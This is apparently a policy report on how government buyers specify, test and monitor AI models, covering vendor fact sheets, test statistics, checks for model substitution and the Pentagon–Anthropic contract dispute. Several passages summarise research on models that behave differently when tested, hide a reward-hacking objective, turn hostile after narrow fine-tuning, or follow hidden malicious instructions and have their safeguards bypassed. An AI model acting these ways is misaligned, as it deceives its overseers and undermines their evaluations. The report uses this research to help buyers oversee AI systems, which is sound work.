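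Terms covering AI features added to software later belong in ordinary software contracts, which people drafting AI clauses may overlook. A contract for office software could require the supplier to ask the city before switching on an AI feature and to let the city switch it off again.

A good clause would spread fastest through cooperative contracts, but few of these seem to contain one yet. Kim and Kesari counted 3,771 provisions in 215 state contracts and found that low shares of them covered transparency and fairness. Their sample included three states, one of which was Utah, which initiated many of NASPO's cooperative contracts.

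### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet

AI companies were hesitant to answer when San José's privacy staff asked how they used data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other cities had the same trouble, and in November 2023 about 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition. By June 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies. Suppliers can take part in some of its work but may not sit on its procurement committee.

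The GovAI Coalition's best-known product is its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a set of 23 open-ended questions for suppliers. It begins with the system's purpose and asks for all configuration options and default settings. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, published a copy, *AI FactSheet* (2025), which includes a question on whether the supplier obtained all its training data legally. The City of San José's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems* asks when the system becomes less accurate and whether the supplier measured accuracy on its training data, which would overstate it. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* requires the supplier to say whether users can stay on the current model after an update and how they can monitor its performance.

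Full answers on a fact sheet would give the benefits agency a good start on specification, verification and change control. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed fact sheets to find out what suppliers write. They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the fact sheet answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

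Suppliers did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets receiving the top score. Twenty-two sheets received the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. No supplier reported results on a publicly available test set.

The answers also differ in how far a buyer can check them.

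| Subject | Example of an answer | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A tool for reviewing building permits | Whether it does this in a trial |
| Benefits | "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | Whether its own staff save as much time |
| Training data | "Tens of thousands of images" | Nothing |
| Accuracy | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Nothing, without the test questions |
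| Bias | A "mandatory human review process" | Who does the reviews and what they have found |

A supplier can truthfully report 90% accuracy even if its assistant fails in the cases that matter most to an agency. For example, an assistant tested on 900 simple households and 100 unusual ones could get every unusual one wrong and still score 90%.

Suppliers gave several reasons for saying so little. Public records laws may let competitors read whatever a supplier sends to a government, and the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* warns that the coalition may publish the answers. One executive would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Many suppliers build on another company's language model and do not know what data it was trained on. Suppliers also use the fact sheet as advertising, since the published ones form a searchable catalogue. Some buyers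 are content with this. A finance specialist at one city told the researchers that how the AI solved the problem mattered, but the technical details did not.

The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate. Suppliers' reports on accessibility have the same weakness. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on these sheets alone, and advise agencies to treat them as the start of a conversation with the supplier. For example, when a supplier writes that performance depends on the use case, the benefits agency can describe its own use and ask again.

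Kim and Kesari want states to require a fact sheet before every contract award and renewal. Judging by the 39 sheets, this would probably add a lot of paperwork but few results. Their "no test, no renewal" proposal would do more, because a supplier cannot satisfy it with a well-written paragraph. Agencies could also learn from one another. An early plan for the GovAI Coalition's registry included reports from agencies that had used a supplier's AI, which would be more independent than anything the supplier wrote.

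Everyone interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* was connected with the coalition, and the researchers volunteered with it. Suppliers that join a group devoted to transparency are probably more open than average, so the wider market may disclose even less. But the sheets were voluntary and many were public, and a supplier might write more in a compulsory form that the agency could keep confidential.

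### Correcting a supplier's model from outside

A buyer that cannot get a model changed may try to correct its outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this approach for an early-warning system that predicts which college students are unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisors can contact them. A public college in Ontario had bought a platform that chose the prediction model automatically. The college's staff could see little of how the platform worked and could not change the model.

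The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica from the records of 168,550 students. They trained it on half the records and kept a quarter (42,138) for the final test. Then they treated the replica as if a supplier controlled it and tried six published methods for making its predictions fairer between groups.

Before any of these corrections, the replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. Its most harmful mistake was to predict success for students who would not finish, because no advisor would then contact them. Among students who did not finish, it made this mistake for 56.3% of international students and 43.8% of domestic ones.

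Two of the six methods widened the gap between the groups. The researchers' versions of both favoured the smaller group, on the assumption that it was worse off. International students were the smaller group, but the replica already rated them more highly. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students and all from "at risk" to "likely to succeed". The share of struggling international students it missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The published rates imply that about four in five of those 706 students did not finish.

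Other methods failed in different ways. One brought the groups' rates close together by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would then have to contact 100 students in the first weeks of term. Another nearly removed the difference in how often it flagged successful men and successful women by predicting success for almost everyone. It missed 83.7% of the women who did not finish, up from 56.1%, and 73.4% of the men, up from 40.6%. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors students suffer persist or get worse.

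Some of these problems would remain if the college owned the model. When groups succeed at different rates, a realistic model cannot satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to choose between them. The assumption about group size was also a choice, and the researchers tested an alternative that favoured the group with the lower predicted success rate. Under that alternative, one method cut the gap from about 16 percentage points to 8.6 but missed more of the struggling domestic students than before, while the other method changed nothing.

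The study covers one college, and the researchers do not know whether the live system makes the same errors as the replica. But it shows that a buyer can learn a good deal about a model whose internals it cannot inspect. McConvey and colleagues measured all these errors using only predictions, group labels and records of who had finished. The college could therefore verify its system much more easily than it could change it.

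The benefits agency can correct more, because it can rewrite its assistant's system prompt and documents, but it could still make the college's mistake. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells many families with lodgers that they do not qualify, and the agency adds an instruction to encourage such families to apply. The assistant will wrongly turn away fewer families, but more ineligible families may apply. The agency should count both kinds of error before and after the change.

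### Public buyers as gatekeepers

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can keep unsuitable AI out of government. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that they lack the digital skills to set requirements and check suppliers' claims, so they are likely to fall back on standards that the industry has written. He also thinks they lack independence, because an agency that wants the benefits of a system is a poor judge of its risks. He would give the task of screening AI systems to an independent authority.

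The Carnegie Endowment (2024) is more hopeful. It notes that the US federal government spends nearly $700 billion a year with outside contractors, and that governments in California use their purchases to press AI suppliers for transparency. But an agency's spending gives a supplier a reason to listen only if someone at the agency can say what is wrong with the product.

The interviews largely support Sanchez-Graells's argument about skill. Even staff who had a good list of questions struggled to judge the answers, and the evidence on British technology buyers suggests a similar problem. Agencies can share some skills, as the coalition does through its templates, but they still need someone who can interpret a test result.

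His point about independence also has support, since several cities made purchases over reviewers' objections. Rebecca's refusal shows that a city can fix part of the problem itself by giving a reviewer outside the purchasing department the power to refuse. She still worked for the city, however, and a council that wanted a particular system badly enough could change the policy. An outside authority would be harder to overrule but would know less about each agency's work.

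A few buyers have obtained changes to AI systems. A privacy specialist at a large city told Kuehnert and colleagues about a supplier whose first answers on the fact sheet were imperfect. The supplier had answered openly because it did not fear a trap, and the city then worked with it to improve the system. The researchers do not say what changed. In another city, a drone supplier admitted that its system was inaccurate in some environments. The city changed its policy and stopped planning to use the system there, but the product stayed the same. In the clearest case, which is federal, Anthropic helped make Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

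In each of these cases the supplier stood to gain from cooperating. Anthropic kept a customer by making Claude more useful, and the drone company avoided a failure that residents would have noticed. A gatekeeper also has to deal with suppliers that do not want to cooperate, and the best-documented success with them in these studies is Rebecca's decision not to buy. A benefits agency that wants the power to refuse a purchase should decide who can use it, and on what grounds, before its staff see the first demonstration.

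## What tests can tell a government buyer

An official who can refuse a purchase still needs evidence about the product. Most agencies have to get it from a black-box test, in which they send the model questions and see only its answers. How much the benefits agency can learn this way depends on how many questions it asks.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the agency asks about 300 invented households and every answer is correct. If the assistant's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

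p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

If a model passes all 300 trials in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 300 questions a day would give about 90 wrong answers a month, and a national service that answers a million queries a month would give 10,000. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

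Bounding the error rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, because 3/300,000 is 0.00001. The agency could afford the supplier's fees for this many trials. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A token is a word or part of one. If each trial uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, 300,000 trials cost $2,700, or several times that if the model reasons at length before it answers. Checking the answers would cost much more, since caseworkers who spent one minute on each would need 5,000 hours. The agency can therefore run tests of this size only where a program can work out the right answer, as it can for income limits.

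Comparing two versions of a model takes a different formula. The number of prompts needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two samples. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the agency needs 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 prompts per version. A rise to 4% would take only 1,100, but a rise to 2.5% would take 13,800.

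The agency can save work by giving both versions the same prompts and counting only the answers that change between right and wrong. If 2% of the answers change from right to wrong and 1% change from wrong to right, about 2,350 prompts are enough to detect the drop in accuracy.

All these figures assume independent trials. If the agency takes 30 households and words each one ten ways, an assistant that misunderstands a household will probably get several of its ten wordings wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per household and ρ is the correlation between results for the same household. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials give the agency about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 5%.

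The sample also has to include enough unusual households. If 1% of applicant households have three employers, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The agency should test several hundred such households as a separate group and report the error rate for that group.

Contract theory predicts that models will do better on the tests that decide a purchase than on similar cases the supplier has not seen. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, examined a similar question by writing more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on them as on the public test, so the result supports the prediction for only some suppliers. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave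 differently, so the agency's invented questions should look like real ones.

### Checking answers against a written specification

Answers about income limits can be checked against an answer key, but for much of a behavioural specification someone has to judge whether each answer complies. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) automated this judging in *SpecEval* for the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They divided the rules into 118 statements and had one model write prompts to test them, keeping 20 prompts per statement. Sixteen models from six developers answered the 2,360 prompts. Judge models, given examples of good and bad answers, then marked each answer as compliant or not.

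The study's main measure had each supplier's model judge its own answers, on the grounds that a model should at least meet its maker's rules in its own judgement. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Google rules were written for a 2022 research chatbot called Sparrow, which may partly explain Google's score.

Suppliers have since replaced the models in this study, and its scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from easy to hard. The benefits agency could still use the method by splitting its own specification into statements and testing each one. It should use more than 20 prompts per statement, because if a model complies with 16 of 20, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

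The judge models were most reliable when a rule was worded exactly. They could easily apply OpenAI's rule that a refusal should usually take one sentence. But its rule on preventing imminent harm required disclaimers and general advice without being prescriptive, and the judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. CPR might have saved the person's life, and Ahmed and colleagues thought the rule's wording was at fault. An agency that based a supplier's payment on such scores would reward worse answers.

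When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce a misleading error rate. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong, and the judge fails 90% of those but also 3% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be 1.8% + 2.94%, or about 4.7%, and more than three-fifths of the failed answers will be correct. Caseworkers should therefore reread the failed answers and a sample of the passed ones before the agency complains to the supplier.

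A test can also reveal faults in the specification before anyone signs a contract. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found more specification violations where leading models disagreed, and it recommends that developers use disagreement to find passages that need clarifying. A buyer can do the same. The benefits agency could give four suppliers' models its draft specification and the details of 500 difficult households. If two models count a student who comes home at weekends as a member of the household and two do not, the agency should add a rule about students. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because all four models might make the same wrong assumption.

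### Admitting uncertainty

The GSA clause calls on models to acknowledge uncertainty, and tests show that they differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures how often each one guesses when it does not know the answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed 4% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at their maximum reasoning effort, each guessed 50% of the time. In November the firm measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

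A model with a low guessing rate is not necessarily the best choice, because a model can lower its rate by declining many questions. The rates below combine the firm's published figures. The rates for Claude assume that the firm's score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which fits the Gemini results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
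| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

Claude gives the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. On these figures, Carbon is a better choice than Claude if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a declined one. A wrong answer probably does that much harm at the benefits agency, since an applicant who gets one may never apply, while an applicant who gets no answer can call a caseworker. Claude might be better for a researcher who checks every answer. However, when Carbon appeared in October, Google offered it only to selected users.

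The figures also show why the agency needs to retest after an upgrade. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but its guessing rate rose from 50% to 59%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the new version as more capable even though it had become worse at the one thing the agency had asked for. The agency could detect a change of this size with about 480 questions that the model cannot answer.

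These tests cover general knowledge, whereas the benefits assistant works from the agency's documents. The agency could measure how often the assistant guesses when its documents lack the answer by removing the page on lodgers and asking 300 questions about lodgers. A good assistant would say that it could not find the rule. The agency should then put the page back and repeat the questions, to check that the assistant does not decline questions it can answer. A contract could set a limit for each kind of failure, such as guessing on no more than 5% of the first set and declining no more than 5% of the second.

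### Giving the same answer twice

Two applicants in the same position should get the same answer, even if they word their questions differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered each question several times.

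The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a question family correctly on every try, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got every family right in at least one of several attempts, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently.

The agency could reduce this kind of unreliability by having the assistant answer each eligibility question three times and passing the case to a caseworker if the answers differ. That would roughly triple the fees, and it would not catch errors that the model makes every time. To find those, the agency needs an answer key and several variants of each household.

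Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly, so the reported failure rates are higher than an agency should expect from ordinary questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which would matter a great deal if applicants could upload photographs of payslips, but not if they only typed questions. The researchers work for Google, whose models were among those tested. They have published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes the rest harder to train on but also harder for outsiders to check.

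If a contract requires only "95% accuracy", it is unclear which of these measures applies. The top five models would all have met a 95% requirement on a single try, but none would have met it if every repeat and variant had to be right. The benefits agency could instead require the assistant to answer at least 90% of household families correctly on all four tries at each of four wordings. A supplier would probably charge more to meet this requirement, but it describes what applicants need.

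### Measuring neutrality

Suppliers and outside testers measure political neutrality differently and reach different results. Anchor Change explains that Anthropic tests its models on thousands of paired prompts about opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for the case for rent control and the other for the case against it, and the grader compares how well the model treats the two. Tokenfeed reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has published the method and the data, so a government can repeat the test or use a different grader.

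The outside tests were less favourable. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI, which evaluated chatbots' answers about news, found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts with a slant to the left, while Grok slanted them to the right. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* describes a study in which popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

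Anthropic and its outside testers could all be right, because their tests measure different things. A model might write equally good essays for and against rent control on request, but mention only the benefits to tenants when asked what rent control does. That model would pass a test of paired requests but fail a test of tone. Voting advice is a separate case because the most neutral answer may be to recommend no party, and an agency can put that instruction in the system prompt.

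Some researchers think it is too early for a verdict. Adam Berinsky, Charles Stewart III and Chara Podimata are studying how chatbots answer questions about elections and are still working out how to analyse their data rigorously, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. As the headline indicates, answers can differ between users, so an agency that tests from a single account could miss a slant that others see.

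A government that requires a "neutral" model without naming a test therefore leaves the supplier to choose one. It would do better to name a test that fits the job. The benefits agency could collect 200 questions about housing policy that applicants have asked, and have two panels with opposing politics grade the model's answers. If it counted only the answers that both panels considered slanted, it would miss some bias, but neither party could easily use the test against suppliers it disliked.

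### The version tested and the version people use

In the autumn of 2026, a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections led to a dispute about what the testers had tested. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, which used popular search queries in voters' own words. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

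Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

If the web results were indeed comparable, Anthropic's objection does not account for the errors. But it raises a real difficulty, because developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as web chatbots. In an earlier test, in January 2024, about 50 election officials and other experts rated as inaccurate half of the answers five models gave to voters' questions. That test also used developer interfaces, and two of its organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the web chatbots might answer differently.

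The benefits agency's assistant, by contrast, would normally run through a developer interface, with the agency's own system prompt and documents, so a published test of the public chatbot would be a poor guide to its behaviour. The agency needs to test the assistant as applicants will use it, with the same model version, reasoning effort, filters and documents, and should record these with the score. If the supplier then says the agency tested the wrong configuration, the agency can repeat the test to settle the dispute.

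The voting study also shows the danger of testing in one language. The chatbots refused, gave an error or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a fifth of the benefits agency's applicants wrote in Spanish and its assistant had these rates, the average rate of unanswered questions would be 17.6%. A buyer who saw only that average would not know that Spanish speakers go without an answer more than twice as often as English speakers.

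### Finding out whether the model has changed

A good test result is of little use if the supplier later replaces the model without telling the agency. Many resellers and cloud companies run open-weight models for customers, and they can save money by storing the weights less precisely, limiting the length of answers or using a smaller model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services with copies of the same six models that the firm ran itself. Twenty-four scored significantly lower. Chance alone would produce perhaps three to five such results, so most of the shortfalls are probably real. Some providers had made mistakes in their software, so a shortfall does not prove cheating.

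Artificial Analysis could make this comparison because anyone can download those models. With a closed model, the agency has to compare the service with another source or with its own past answers. Researchers published three methods for this in 2026:

- *KBF* (2026) asks questions at the edge of what a model knows, where a cheaper model tends to give different answers. An auditor first collects stable answers from the supplier's official service, and then puts the same questions to a reseller.
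- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two possible next words. A small change in the model can tip the balance, so the auditor repeats these prompts regularly and watches for a shift in the answers.
- *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest changes of settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves a few answers that are very unlikely to have come from the advertised model.

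In its tests, *KBF* caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarm in 16 checks of unchanged services. The formula for error-free trials puts the miss rate below about 2%, but with only 16 clean checks, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. An agency should therefore repeat the check before it accuses a reseller of fraud.

The method in *KBF* would not help if the original supplier changed the official service, since the auditor uses that service as the reference. Border inputs are more useful in that case because the agency compares the service with its own earlier records. In laboratory tests, the border input method cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies on answers alone. A small agency can therefore afford regular monitoring, which would help it enforce the duty to report material changes within seven days.

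Partial substitution is the hardest to catch. If a reseller diverts 10% of requests to another model, a batch of 30 questions has a 96% chance of including at least one diverted request (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the agency does not know which answer came from the other model, and one odd answer may be due to chance. *API-TAIL* detects low rates of substitution with a small number of queries, although its developers tested it on mixtures of models they created themselves.

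None of these methods shows whether a change is for the better. A supplier might have replaced the model with an improved one, or fixed a security flaw. After an alarm, the benefits agency would still have to rerun its household questions to find out whether the advice has got worse.

### What access beyond the answers adds

Testers can sometimes see more than a model's answers. Some services report log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Testers call this grey-box access. White-box access means having the model's weights. A supplier may also let testers see its records, including the training data and the results of its own tests.

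| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Measuring error rates, comparing versions, detecting many changes |
| Log probabilities | Detecting small changes from fewer answers |
| Weights | Proving that two copies are identical, examining how the model works inside, retraining it |
| Supplier's records | Tracing a fault to its cause, checking claims about earlier tests |

Grey-box access seems to be losing its advantage for detecting changes. The border-input method performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, although it used only the model's text output. An agency that has the weights can check for changes without statistics. It can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the checksum of the version it approved. The Pentagon could do this with a model in its own enclave if its contract allowed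 it to examine the file.

Greater access matters more when testers would not think to look for the fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden aim, and the team that could only ask the model questions did not. Four teams are too few for a reliable comparison, and the fault was artificial. But the result is plausible, because the training data contained documents about the flaws that the model had learned to exploit.

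The benefits agency rarely needs this much access. The agency will learn more about how often the assistant miscounts lodgers by asking it 3,800 questions than by examining its weights. A defence ministry has a much stronger reason to ask for the weights and the training data if it fears that a foreign supplier has trained a model to behave badly only in a crisis. OMB's advice that agencies avoid demanding the weights is therefore reasonable for most purchases but not all.

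### Testing by government bodies

Government specialists can do some of this testing for the agencies that buy models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models from American and foreign developers. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from China's DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. An agency whose assistant reads documents from strangers needs this kind of result, and few agencies could produce it themselves.

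CAISI also measured something close to political neutrality, and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Answers to this test are easier to mark right or wrong than answers to most neutrality tests, because many of the narratives contain false statements of fact. The American government had an interest in DeepSeek failing, so a foreign buyer might want to rerun the test.

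The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, often tests models before their release. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 and found a way round the safeguards of every one, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information from one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. A buyer can conclude that safeguards improve when developers work on them, but that it should not rely on them completely.

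Both bodies concentrate on security and on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and neither can test how every agency's assistant handles that agency's rules. Agencies can run those tests themselves on GSA's USAi platform, which opened in August 2025 with models from four companies. The benefits agency could put the same 3,800 household questions to models from all four before choosing one. That would produce at least 15,200 answers, which a program could grade overnight if the agency had written an answer key.

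A sensible division of work would have specialists test for hidden faults and resistance to attack, which takes expertise and sometimes privileged access. Agencies would test whether the model's advice is right, since they know the rules and the applicants. Suppliers' cooperation with the specialists is largely voluntary, so a buyer that relies on an official test should make cooperation with it a condition of the contract.

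### How far a buyer can change what it finds

If the tests reveal a fault, the agency can try to correct it by changing the configuration or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples. For fine-tuning, the agency needs either the model's weights or a service through which the supplier does the training.

Prompts and settings can change a model's behaviour considerably. Suppliers use them too. Anthropic, for example, uses system-level prompts as well as training to try to make Claude politically even-handed. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to the company's own Model Spec. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, then restored the previous version of the model. A benefits agency could change the system prompt itself, but to restore an old version it would need a contract that kept that version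 available.

The agency can also often choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. Longer reasoning might therefore correct a mistake in adding up a family's income, but it would do little to correct a misread photograph of a payslip.

In the largest experiment on the effects of prompting and further training, Hackenburg and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A buyer can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially without building its own, but may worsen a quality it isn't measuring.

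In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 to remove its political censorship. Its staff identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. In the company's own tests, the new version answered questions that the original had avoided and did about as well at mathematics and reasoning. A government could do the same with an open-weight model if it had a few specialists and a clear idea of the behaviour it wanted.

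Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives the user code with security flaws and does not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. An agency might train a model on flawed data by accident, for example by using thousands of old case files without noticing that many of the decisions in them were wrong.

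Income limits change every year, so they belong in the benefits agency's system prompt and documents. Fine-tuning suits habits that should stay the same, such as asking about lodgers before stating a limit, but the agency must repeat the training and the tests whenever it moves to a new model. After either kind of correction, the agency should rerun all its test questions, not just those about the fault.

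## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over terms tested in court

When it buys an AI model, the Pentagon has most of what the benefits agency lacks: a very large budget, its own testers, closed computing environments for running models, and several suppliers that want its business. Its dispute with Anthropic therefore gives some idea of how much control a strong buyer can have. In 2026 the two sides disagreed about one contract term, and the lawsuits that followed revealed many details of how the military tests and replaces a model.

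### From a contract to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. An August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a relationship that went well at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

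In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War), ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. Two months later, GSA's first draft clause for civilian agencies contained a similar term.

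Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

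Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

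The Pentagon partly succeeded in this negotiation. Before making any threats, it persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions, which a benefits agency would be very unlikely to manage. It then made threats that no ordinary customer could make, but these did not persuade Anthropic to give up the remaining two.

### What Anthropic could do to a model it had delivered

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons, most of them about technology, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Lin compared them with the evidence and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

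| The Pentagon's concern | The evidence before Judge Lin |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the Pentagon stopped arguing that it could |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data | A deployed model is static, and Anthropic must train a whole new model to replace it |
| A new version could contain hidden faults | The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it |
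| Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations | It had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the Pentagon called |

The acceptance tests resemble the ones a benefits agency might run. Testers compare a new version's answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, though it responds to requests and feedback.

The evidence is stronger on access than on testing. Parloff, who covered a July hearing for Lawfare, notes that both sides agreed to a final decision on the written record, so no witness was cross-examined. Two Anthropic executives supplied the main technical declarations. The Pentagon runs the systems and had a strong reason to dispute the executives' account of access, but it did not. It also offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, but that is weaker support for believing the tests would catch every problem.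 In Anthropic's experiment with a model that had a hidden objective, the team that could only ask the model questions failed to find the objective.

The usage policy, by contrast, worked only through the contract. It could still influence what the military did, because a cautious contractor might refuse to risk a breach. But if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause on 27 February, the deployed model's answers would not have changed.

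The Pentagon's lawyers came close to acknowledging this. They told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model in advance to reflect its own moral judgments, whatever rights the Pentagon had under the contract. Lin treated this argument as a sign that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the clause. The argument also shows that an any-lawful-use clause lets the buyer ask for anything lawful but does not describe what the model should do when asked.

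### The refusals at the CDC

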